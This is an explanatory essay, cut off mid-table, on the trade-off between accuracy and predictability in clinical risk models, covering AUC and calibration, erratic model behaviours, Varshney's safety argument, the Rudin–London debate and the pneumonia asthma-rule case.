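# Predictability and accuracy in clinical risk models: the case for removing erratic behaviour, and what it costs

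## What a clinical risk score does, and four ways it can behave unpredictably

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, such as an alert or a suggested dose. One common form is the risk score, a number that estimates how likely a patient is to suffer a particular outcome within a set time, such as death in hospital or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. Doctors have long added up these scores by hand from published point tables, but software increasingly derives them from the records of past patients.

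Some designers of learned scores accept slightly lower measured accuracy to get a model whose behaviour people can predict, because an unexpected error can kill a patient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the accuracy figures measure and what it means to predict a model's behaviour.

### From patient records to an alert

ADNEX, a model that illustrates the usual steps, estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) lists its nine inputs, which include the patient's age, the tumour's diameter and the blood marker CA125. Its developers had the records of 5,909 patients from 1999 to 2012 and knew whether each patient's tumour had turned out to be malignant.

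Training is a search for the formula that best fits those known endings. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, write the quantity to minimise as an average loss:

average loss = (1/m) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here m is the number of patients, xᵢ is one patient's inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's output for that patient, yᵢ is what happened, and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between f(xᵢ) and yᵢ. No term in this average measures whether the model makes medical sense, so a pattern that lowers the loss stays in the formula whether it reflects physiology or the practices of one hospital.

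Many risk models calculate in log-odds. If p is the probability of the outcome, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of z correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 1 to 99 | about 1% |
| −2.2 | 1 to 9 | about 10% |
| −1.1 | 1 to 3 | about 25% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 9 to 1 | about 90% |

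The log-odds scale is convenient because contributions from different inputs add. How much a given increase in log-odds changes a patient's risk depends on the starting risk. One extra unit raises a 10% risk to 23%, but a 50% risk to 73%. An additive model is particularly easy to inspect and edit because its total on this scale is a sum of separate curves, one for each input or pair of inputs, and a person can plot and change each curve.

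A probability recommends nothing until somebody chooses a threshold above which to act. Wynants and colleagues derive it from costs. For a well-calibrated model (a term that gets its definition below), and counting a correct decision to leave a patient alone as free of cost, the threshold is

t = C / (C + B)

where C is the harm of an unneeded intervention and B the benefit of a needed one. In their worked example, 5% of women who have an unneeded operation suffer severe harm. Severe illness or death follows in 95% of missed cancers and 15% of detected ones, so the benefit of detection is 80. The threshold is then 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. At 6% the model catches 98% of the cancers and correctly clears 61% of the benign tumours. At 50% the figures are 76% and 90%. Reasonable people put the line in different places: Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive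 AI models to support medical decisions*, report that clinicians from several countries proposed anything from 5% to 40% for ADNEX.

*Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* proposes a workflow for preventing falls on hospital wards. It flags each patient whose score is above the threshold and lists the factors that raised or lowered the score, such as age 85, recent surgery or sedatives. A clinician then decides whether the flag fits the patient and plans care accordingly.

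### What the accuracy figures measure

The most quoted figure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 on 894 women whose data its developers had not used, so a woman with a malignant tumour would score higher than a woman with a benign one about nine times in ten.

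The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX output by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies, would reveal this failure. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 women with a predicted risk of 30% should turn out to have cancer.

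Both figures overstate a model's performance if developers compute them on the patients used to train it. Developers therefore keep some patients from the same data source, typically around 30%, out of training and report the model's performance on them, called held-out accuracy. Patients from elsewhere are a harder test, though some models perform almost as well on them. Alkan and colleagues describe a tool for first-episode psychosis with an AUC of 0.74 in internal tests and 0.73 at other sites. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which a large vendor of hospital record software sells, did much worse. The vendor reported an AUC interval of 0.76 to 0.83, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from outside studies.

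Even an accurately estimated AUC is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform equally well overall, at 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding, and another does worse as fog thickens. The performance of two more depends on both conditions in a fairly simple way. For the last two, any pattern is hard to find, if there is one. Passengers can plan around failures that are tied to fog, but not around failures with no apparent pattern.

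In a clinical setting, predictability is how well a person can say in advance what a model will output for a patient and where it will be wrong.

### Four kinds of erratic behaviour

The most obvious fault is a predicted risk that moves in the wrong direction. For example, a 68-year-old man with pneumonia and failing kidneys might have a creatinine level of 3 mg/dL on Monday and a predicted risk of death of 20%. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. On Tuesday his creatinine has risen to 6 mg/dL and nothing else has changed, but his predicted risk has fallen to 14%.

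Real records produce curves of this shape. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, fitted additive models to data on pneumonia patients from 1989 and found that creatinine above 5 mg/dL was associated with lower mortality, after adjustment for the other recorded inputs. In intensive-care records spanning three decades, they found a lower risk of death at blood sodium above 155 mEq/L, a dangerous level, than at 145. Their explanation is that severely abnormal results prompt aggressive and effective care, so a model given only the test result predicts a lower risk for those patients. In their simulations, treatment decisions that followed a threshold produced the same shapes, and the intensive-care records show fluid replacement increasing where the sodium risk falls. This makes the explanation plausible, though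 observational records cannot prove it. The best-known example of a wrong-way effect is a pneumonia model in which a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk.

Neural networks can also underestimate the risk for sicker patients, and with less warning. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues tested models of hospital death on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades eye, verbal and motor responses, with lower scores being worse. For a patient with full eye and verbal scores, one network predicted a risk of 0.58 when the motor score was 3 out of 6, but 0.01 when it was 1, the worst possible score.

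A score can also jump when an input barely changes. Suppose a nurse measures a woman's systolic blood pressure at 81 mmHg, and the predicted risk is 9%. Five minutes later the cuff reads 79 and the predicted risk is 15%, though a two-point difference is well within the cuff's normal variation. This example is invented, but in the 1989 pneumonia data Lengerich and colleagues found a sharp rise in risk just below 80, which they attribute to doctors following a round-number protocol. Alert thresholds also create steps. As Wynants and colleagues note, two patients at 5.9% and 6.1% fall on either side of a 6% threshold and may get different care, but everyone who knows the threshold knows where that step is. A jump inside the score can occur anywhere, and the clinician has no reason to look for it.

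Two equally accurate versions of a model can also disagree about the same patient. Suppose a hospital trains its sepsis model twice on the same records and gets an AUC of 0.80 both times. The runs differed only in the random starting point of the training, but for a man of 54 recovering from bowel surgery, one version gives a risk of 4% and the other 19%. The hospital's alert fires at 10%, so whether it fires for him depends on which version the hospital installed. The AUCs match because the two versions make their mistakes on different patients. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, warn that some algorithms do not produce identical decisions even when trained in identical circumstances. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity and have ways to measure it.

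The fourth fault concerns patients unlike any in the data. Suppose a pregnant woman of 24 with sickle-cell disease arrives at a hospital whose mortality model was trained mostly on data from elderly men. The screen shows 3%, but it could as easily have shown 30%, because the data included no similar patients to constrain the formula. Even the probabilities of her outcomes are unknown, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. On the screen, though, the figure looks the same as a well-founded 3%. Challen and colleagues list this mismatch between training data and use among the short-term safety problems of medical AI. Ordinary differences can cause it. One eye-scan system they describe worked on images from one make of scanner and failed on images from another.

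Held-out accuracy is a poor way to detect these faults, because the held-out patients resemble the training patients and few of them are extreme. Pias and colleagues therefore built test cases by pushing the vital signs of real, stable patients into dangerous ranges. When a single vital sign was critical, a logistic regression (a model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results) recognised only 37.7% of the cases, and two neural networks recognised 37.8% and 22.4%. However, most of the cases came from five patient records, and the researchers labelled nearly all the cases by rule, counting any sustained critical value as a predicted death. Since many real patients with one bad vital sign survive, the test is better evidence that the scores barely react to dangerous values than that they are wrong about who dies.

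### Inaccurate, opaque or unpredictable

These problems also occur in transparent models. The cliff at a blood pressure of 80 appeared in an additive model, and the researchers found it because every curve in such a model can be inspected. The logistic regression in the hospital-death tests was about as transparent as a learned model gets, and its output was smooth and consistent. Yet when the researchers raised six vital signs to critically high values at once, its predicted risk of death fell in every case. Anyone with the weights could have worked that out beforehand. Transparency makes it possible to find such faults, but someone still has to check for them.

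A model can be wrong and still be predictable. A score that always reads ten percentage points too high is inaccurate, but staff who know this can subtract ten. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) separates predictability from reliability because reliability concerns whether a system fails, and a failure can be predictable. A model can also be predictable when staff don't understand its internals. If its errors cluster in patients on dialysis, staff can learn to distrust its scores for those patients. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes prediction, which has to come before the system runs, from explanation, which usually comes after a failure.

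How predictable a model is also depends on who is predicting it. A designer can study the model's curves for weeks, while a clinician has a number, perhaps a short list of factors, and many other patients to see. Giving clinicians the curves may help less than designers hope. *An Evaluation of the Doctor Interpretability of GA2Ms*, which studied additive models with curves for pairs of inputs, found that interpretability depends on how complicated the curves are. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, asks how a doctor can be confident that a model suits a given patient without knowing the whole training process.

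Doctors mostly can't predict when a commercial risk score will be wrong. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which is proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. It reports AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, large differences between institutions, a low share of correct alerts and a heavy alert burden. Ward staff will learn from experience that many alerts are false, but they will find it harder to learn which ones.

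### Rules, learned models and language models

Older decision support had less of this problem. Experts wrote its rules, ideally from published evidence, and the software applied them. For example, a rule might show a warning if a patient's potassium is above a set level and the doctor orders a drug that raises it. A person can read the rule and know what it will do for any patient. Challen and colleagues write that such systems behave predictably and usually reduce clinical errors, though they sometimes introduce hazards of their own. Rules are also easy to correct. When a regulator withdraws a drug, someone can edit the rule the same day, whereas a learned model does not yet have records from after the withdrawal to learn from.

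Rule-based systems are predictable but crude. They have struggled with the breadth of information used in diagnosis, and their risk curves can miss what happens in hospitals. APACHE II, a hand-built severity score for intensive care, adds risk as creatinine rises and never subtracts any. In recent intensive-care data, Lengerich and colleagues found that observed risk peaks at around 3.5 mg/dL and then declines. A model that learned this decline would fit those records better, but it would be harder to predict and further from physiology than APACHE II, and it would rank some of the sickest patients as safer.

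Clinicians and patients now also put medical questions to large language models, the systems behind general-purpose chatbots. These are harder to test than a risk score. A pneumonia score has a fixed list of inputs, so someone can run creatinine from 1 to 10 and look for a dip in the predicted risk. A typed question has no fixed inputs to vary in this way, and the answer is prose. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, general-purpose models also have no specification to check them against, because they aren't limited to one task or one population of cases. Testers have to reword the question, ask it again and compare the answers.

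## Why a less accurate model might be safer

A model can have high held-out accuracy and still behave erratically on some of the patients it could harm most, so a hospital might reasonably choose a less accurate one. Varshney (2016) argues for this choice in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, using a definition of safety from the general engineering literature.

### The argument and a missing step

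In that definition, an unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity is above some threshold, so a missed case of sepsis is a harm but a blurry video stream is only a nuisance. Risk is the expected severity of harm, and its probabilities are known, unlike those of epistemic uncertainty. A hospital faces a risk if it knows that its sepsis score misses 5 cases in every 1,000 patients. If it then uses the score in a maternity ward, where nobody has tested it, it also faces epistemic uncertainty.

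1. A system is safe to the extent that both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events are low.
2. Training minimises average loss on past patients, which does nothing about epistemic uncertainty.
3. Some constraints on a model reduce epistemic uncertainty, such as a requirement that people can read it or that all its inputs are causes of the outcome.
4. Therefore a constrained model can be safer than an unconstrained one even if its held-out accuracy is lower.

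The second premise concerns the average loss from the previous section, which statisticians call empirical risk. As the number of training patients grows, it approaches the model's average loss over the whole population they came from. Varshney points out that this guarantees little. Future patients may come from a different population, and often nobody can know how different. Even within one population, some kinds of patient are too rare to appear in the training data, and the model's output for them depends entirely on the assumptions built into its form. The guarantee also applies to long-run averages, whereas a clinic may use the model on a handful of people, and the penalty for a wrong prediction is not the same as the harm to a person. These problems matter little to a website choosing which news story to show first, because it has billions of clicks to learn from and each mistake does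 little harm.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example of the third premise, a neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images. The word describes the equipment, not anything inside the patient. Hospitals tend to use portable machines for people too ill to move, so the word helps prediction until the model is used at a hospital that x-rays everyone with them. Rudin thinks a readable model would have exposed the problem.

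Varshney concedes that such constraints may reduce accuracy, but only when the model is tested on patients from the same population it was trained on. On patients from other populations, the constrained model might even be more accurate.

The argument establishes only that a constrained model can be safer. Showing that a particular model is safer also requires showing that the fall in uncertainty outweighs the rise in known errors. Varshney does not specify how to weigh one against the other, and much of the later disagreement is about how to do so.

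### Four strategies from engineering

Inherently safe design, one of four general safety strategies that Varshney adapts to machine learning, removes a hazard instead of controlling it. For example, an airship without hydrogen is safer than one with hydrogen and precautions against sparks. In a learned model, the hazard is a pattern that won't last, and designers can remove it by inspecting a readable model or by leaving out inputs that don't cause the outcome. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. Because the team had insisted on readable rules, it noticed that some predictive inputs reflected contracts that bound staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period, so the pattern would not hold in future. Varshney and Alemzadeh do not count explaining and repairing an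 unreadable model after training as inherently safe design, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions.

Safety reserves are the equivalent of building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Here the reserve covers unknown conditions, written θ, such as how common the disease will be or which kinds of patient will arrive. Designers look for the model h with the smallest value of

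max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)]

R(h, θ) is the model's average loss if the conditions turn out to be θ. R*(θ) is the loss of the best model someone could have chosen knowing θ in advance. The difference in the brackets is the avoidable part of the loss, and the maximum picks out the conditions where it is largest. Without the subtraction, conditions that are hard for every model would dominate the choice.

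A safe-fail system remains safe when it stops working, as an electrical circuit does when a fuse blows. A model can fail safely by withholding its prediction and referring the patient to a person. Many systems do this when a score is close to the decision threshold. Varshney warns that this rule works only where the training data included many similar patients. For a rare combination of inputs, even a score far from the threshold means very little, so he would always send such cases for manual review.

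Procedural safeguards are measures outside the model, such as audits, staff training, warnings and the publication of training data. A hospital could combine these safeguards and refusals with a complex, accurate model, since neither requires a simpler formula. Varshney's argument therefore supports giving up accuracy only if the safeguards and refusals leave too much uncertainty.

### A break-even calculation

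In an invented example, a hospital is choosing between two models that warn of death on the ward. Model A, which is complex, misses 40 deaths per 10,000 patients, and model B, which is simple enough to inspect, misses 50. However, there is a probability q that A has a defect the tests could not reveal, such as a reliance on the word "portable". In use, this defect would add 100 misses per 10,000 patients.

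A's expected number of misses is 40 + 100q and B's is 50, so A is better only if q is below 0.10.

In general, the break-even probability is the number of deaths that A's extra accuracy would catch, divided by the number of misses that the defect would add. A would be better when q is below 0.50 if the defect added 20 misses, but only when q is below 0.02 if it added 500.

Early detection also favours A. Suppose staff discover the defect after 2,000 patients and replace A with B. Over all 10,000 patients, they will miss 68 deaths instead of 140, and the break-even probability rises to about 0.36. Good monitoring can therefore justify using a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

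The example favours B by assuming that a simple model has no hidden defects. If B has a similar defect with probability r, A is better whenever q − r is below 0.10. The choice depends on how many more defects inspection removes from B than testing removes from A. A's advantage of ten fewer deaths may also be due to chance, because a single test on 10,000 people can easily produce a gap of that size if the two models miss mostly different patients.

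The hardest number to obtain is q. Testing A on more patients from the same hospital won't reveal it, because the defect doesn't show there. The evidence has to come from how similar models performed elsewhere. Even if a hospital followed up 29 comparable models and found no defect in any of them, it would have barely enough evidence to conclude with 95% confidence that q is below 0.10. Some fields have a much worse record. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites an assessment of models that detected Covid-19 from chest x-rays. Many of them had high diagnostic accuracy but relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

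If nobody can estimate q, the hospital could apply the worst-case formula, counting misses as the loss and treating A and B as the only models available.

| Misses per 10,000 patients | A has no defect | A has the defect | Largest avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 140 | 90 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The rule selects B because B's worst avoidable loss is 10, against 90 for A. It gives this answer whatever q is, which is both its attraction and its weakness. If q were 0.001, choosing B would guard against a defect that almost certainly isn't there, and would result in almost ten extra missed deaths per 10,000 patients.

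A rough range for q is often enough to choose between A and B. The hospital should choose A if everyone agrees that q is below 0.05, and B if everyone agrees that it is above 0.20. When the plausible range includes 0.10, the calculation can't settle the choice, and the hospital has to decide how many known misses it will accept to avoid a possible disaster.

### Measuring how far a model can stray

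Another way to deal with the uncertainty is to look for the defect before anyone uses the model. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a team that includes Varshney, propose a measure called maximum deviation. It is the largest gap between a model f and a trusted reference model f₀ over a stated set of inputs C:

max over x in C of D(f(x), f₀(x))

D measures the gap between the two outputs, such as the difference between two predicted probabilities. The reference could be a long-established medical score such as CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk, or an earlier version of the model that a regulator has approved. C should contain every input the model might receive, including unlikely ones such as a body temperature of 27°C. The measure is therefore very different from held-out accuracy, which gives rare patients almost no weight.

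Checking every possible patient is usually impractical. Ten inputs with twenty possible values each give about ten trillion combinations. But if the model is a sum of ten single-input curves, its highest possible total is the sum of the curves' highest points, and its lowest is the sum of their lowest points. A computer can find both by reading 200 values. When the reference is a constant, such as the average risk, the maximum deviation occurs at one of these two extremes. This shortcut works only if the inputs in C can vary independently of one another.

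Decision trees allow a different shortcut. A tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, and gives everyone in a leaf the same output. To compare a tree of eight leaves with a reference tree of ten, a computer needs at most 80 comparisons, one for each pair of leaves that could contain the same patient. For models that combine many trees, Wei and colleagues could calculate upper and lower bounds on the deviation. They left a comparable method for neural networks to future work. Their argument for simple models is therefore partly practical, because people can find a simple model's worst case but often can't find a complex one's.

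Their case studies used income and lending data, with no medical examples. In the income data, the search found an odd dip in one curve of an additive model, without anyone having to examine every curve. The model predicted unusually low odds of a high income for people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759, although people who report such losses usually earn a lot. The dip resembles the fall in predicted risk at high creatinine levels.

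A large deviation doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. In the researchers' simplified mortgage example, the additive model disagreed sharply with the reference tree about one group of applicants because the tree gave them all the same 65% chance of approval. The additive model reasonably lowered the chance for applicants with more debt and less income, so the reference tree may have been the one that needed correcting. Greater complexity didn't always allow larger deviations either. In one test on a forest of decision trees, the upper bound on the deviation fell as the researchers added trees.

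The method does not account for how likely each patient is, so it may also report a large gap for a combination of inputs that could never occur. Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large value as a reason to investigate and warn against choosing models by this number alone. The search could reveal a specific defect to repair in the example hospital's model, but an unremarkable result would not provide a value for q.

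### Rudin's reply: a readable model may cost nothing

So far, the simpler model has been assumed to be less accurate. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data are carefully prepared and consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and blood pressure. If that held in the break-even example, B would also miss about 40 deaths, leaving no reason to accept any chance of a hidden defect.

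One of her examples is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and reprocessing the data. In practice, a team that understands its first model can build a better second one, and comparisons on fixed data leave out this benefit.

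She also discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. It has more than 130 inputs, but a learned model of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Long lists of inputs also make a score less predictable. If staff mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain at least one mistake, and two people with the same details may get different scores.

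The method behind the three rules puts an explicit price on simplicity. It searches for the model with the smallest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the method keeps an extra rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Designers can therefore state in advance how much accuracy they would give up for a shorter model. Rudin admits that the search can be computationally hard and that building a readable model takes time and expertise.

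Rudin's evidence is weaker for medicine than her tone suggests. She reports that she has never met a high-stakes problem that required an unreadable model, but this is one researcher's experience, drawn from healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her position is harder to defend for medical images. Grote argues that where a deep neural network performs extremely well on a clinical task, a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to match it. He describes a readable neural network for mammograms, on which Rudin also worked. It compares breast lesions with typical examples it has learned, and its AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have compared, so the effect of readability on accuracy in that case is unknown.

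Rudin proposes that regulators forbid an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing an unreadable model to publish the accuracy of readable alternatives. Even the weaker rule would help here, because hospitals would then know whether the gap between A and B is ten deaths or none.

### London's objection: test the model, whether or not anyone understands it

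The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that validated accuracy matters more than understanding. As Grote presents his reasoning, medicine already accepts many treatments whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. London would judge models the same way, preferably in randomised trials that measure patients' health, and would not reject a model that passed just because it was opaque. A readable model may even mislead doctors, who can mistake its associations for causes.

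The history of medicine partly supports this objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for much of the twentieth century on the plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent more recurrences, until trials showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. A doctor who rejects a model's curve because it looks wrong is also relying on a theory that may be false. If A misses ten fewer deaths than B and has no defect, more patients will die if doctors choose B because people can understand it.

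Grote replies that hospitals learn less from trials of models than from trials of drugs. A drug's effects often carry over reasonably well to similar patients elsewhere, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the cameras or record-keeping there differ. He cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Grote adds that good average performance doesn't show that a model is right about a particular patient, and that London's approach leaves doctors with little to do except defer to the model.

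A defender of London could answer that each hospital should test the model locally and keep checking it. This would help with common failures such as bad lighting, which show up within days. It would help less with a defect that affects one patient in a thousand, because a small hospital might take years to see enough cases to notice it.

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply to London by appealing to patients' health, the same standard London uses. A prediction helps a patient only through what doctors and patients do with it, so a less accurate model that they understand may sometimes lead to better health than a more accurate one that they don't. The trials London prefers could test this claim, since they would measure patients' health as well as predictive accuracy.

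Fairness is a separate reason to accept lower accuracy. HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues on how to allocate dialysis machines when there are too few for the patients who need them. They would use an interpretable model from the start, even a less accurate one, so that the procedures and reasons are clear in advance. This argument would hold even if the black-box model had no hidden defects.

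London's demand for testing also applies to simple models, because a predictable model can be wrong in the same way every day, like the logistic regression in the hospital-death tests. Such a model would not be safe under Varshney's definition, which covers known risk as well as uncertainty. Staff can correct a steady error only after someone compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. Even the figure of 50 misses for model B has to come from such a comparison.

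*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) examines the main arguments over whether clinical AI must be explainable. Grote accepts that the size of any trade-off is an empirical question and that new types of model could change the answer. If a gap in accuracy remains, he thinks the choice may come down to values. He would rather have a model whose workings people understand reasonably well, and which performs steadily in different hospitals, than one that performs very well in some conditions and fails badly in others.

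## Removing a learned effect that experts reject: the pneumonia models

In the mid-1990s, a research team in Pittsburgh faced a similar choice to the hospital with models A and B. Its most accurate model for predicting pneumonia deaths was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because nobody could find out everything it had learned. Twenty years later, Rich Caruana, who had helped train the models as a graduate student and is now at Microsoft Research, fitted an additive model to the same records that doctors could read and correct.

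### Sending low-risk patients home

Treating a low-risk pneumonia patient at home costs far less than a hospital stay and is usually safer and more comfortable. Researchers on the Pittsburgh project wanted to identify low-risk patients before admission. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the ideal as a model with a few key inputs that an undecided doctor could work out on paper.

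Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 US hospitals. The 46 inputs ranged from age and existing diseases to blood tests and x-ray findings. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died.

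All of these patients had been in hospital, so the records could not show how any of them would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore assumed that a patient who was very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital could have tested this assumption, but they considered it unethical because it would probably have sent some severely ill people home.

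The project was already giving up one kind of accuracy for safety. Its clinicians wanted to keep the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to only about 1%. Ambrosino and colleagues trained a program that learns if-then rules, varying the penalty for labelling a patient low-risk who then died. When this penalty equalled the one for labelling a survivor high-risk, the rules classified about 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because they put nearly everyone in the low-risk group, including 422 people who died. With a penalty 30 times as high, the rules classified only about 45% of patients correctly, but just 15 of the 1,521 people in the low-risk group died.

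### The asthma rule

A typical rule gave a low risk to patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the program also produced a stranger rule, which predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the lower death rate among patients with asthma was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that hospitals then usually admitted them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that relied on their low death rate would recommend sending them home, but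 home treatment was not safe for them because the low rate depended on the care they received in hospital.

The 1995 and 1997 papers both list asthma among the inputs, but neither mentions the rule, so the story of its discovery depends on Caruana's later accounts. The pattern itself is better documented, because the 2015 model learned it again from the 1990s project's data.

The team concluded that the neural network had almost certainly learned the same thing. Caruana and colleagues list three ways they could have repaired it. They could have retrained the network without asthmatics, removed asthma from its inputs, or recorded every asthmatic in the training data as having died. All three require knowing about the defect. The team knew about asthma only because a different, readable program had produced it as a rule, and the network might contain other dangerous patterns that did not appear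 in the rules. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home too. In the terms Varshney later used, the asthma error was a known risk and the possible undetected patterns were epistemic uncertainty.

The team chose logistic regression instead. The model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the effect was in a single negative weight, which anyone could change to zero or a positive number.

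Readable rules were a weaker safeguard than the story suggests. In the 1997 comparison, each rule set contained between 90 and 427 rules, and when rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side. Reading them all would have been slow, and with the asthma rule deleted, the prediction for a patient with asthma would still have depended on whichever other rules applied. Caruana also reports that the later additive model linked chest pain and heart disease with a lower risk of death, but the rule-based program had learned no such rules. He believes the network had learned both patterns, but he inferred this from the data because nobody could see them in the network.

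### How much accuracy the team gave up

Caruana and colleagues report an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. On the other, the gap is only about 0.02. The larger gap makes the team's decision appear to sacrifice a lot of accuracy, but it is partly due to how the team built the logistic regression.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) describes a second group of 2,287 patients. This group included people treated at home, and the models predicted a broader outcome: death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The researchers trained each model on increasing numbers of patients and tested it on another 686.

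| Model | AUC with 800 training patients | AUC with 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.862 | 0.863 |
| Simple Bayes (treats inputs as independent evidence) | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Learned rules | 0.839 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.829 | 0.774 |

Logistic regression did much worse with twice as much data, which should not happen to a well-built model. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the way they chose its inputs may be the cause. At 800 patients, the network's lead was about 0.03. Its final lead over the learned rules, which people could read, was 0.012, which was not statistically significant with 686 test patients.

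The differences were even smaller on the original 14,199 patients. The 1997 comparison measured the death rate among patients each model predicted would survive, and all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues calculated that reliably establishing a difference from logistic regression would take at least 27,000 patients, and more than two million for some pairs of models.

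Small differences can still matter for a common disease. In the 2005 test, the network recommended home treatment for 394 patients, five of whom had a bad outcome. Doctors had sent home only 280, five of whom also had a bad outcome. Cooper, Caruana and colleagues estimated that following the network in US emergency departments could save about $1.5 billion a year, and they concluded that researchers should seek the highest possible predictive performance.

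However, 132 of the 394 patients had been treated in hospital. The calculation assumes they would have done equally well at home, the same assumption the asthma rule had undermined. It would count anyone who recovered because of hospital care as a success for the network's advice to stay at home. The estimated savings therefore can't show that the team was wrong to reject the network.

### A model made of curves

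The 2015 model is an additive model with pairs of inputs, which its developers call a GA2M. It calculates

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

β₀ is a baseline that is the same for every patient. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one input, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. Each fⱼₖ does this for two inputs together, and a person can view it as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which there are no pairs and every curve is a straight line, so it can't represent a temperature that is dangerous when it is either too low or too high. A GA2M can, though it still can't represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once.

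The training program first fits the single-input curves, building them from many small decision trees. It then freezes those curves and searches for pairs of inputs that explain some of the remaining error. The pneumonia model kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms. Caruana and colleagues repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the results, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in one sample. The spread among the 100 versions also gives rough error bars for each curve.

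Finally, the program shifts each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and it adjusts β₀ to compensate. Removing a term then leaves these patients' average log-odds unchanged. Without this step, removing a curve with an average of +0.3 would lower their average log-odds by 0.3.

### What the curves showed

Caruana and colleagues tested the method on the 14,199 pneumonia patients, using the original training and test split. They also used it to predict which patients would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days of discharge. That dataset had 195,901 training patients, 100,823 test patients and 3,956 inputs.

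| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
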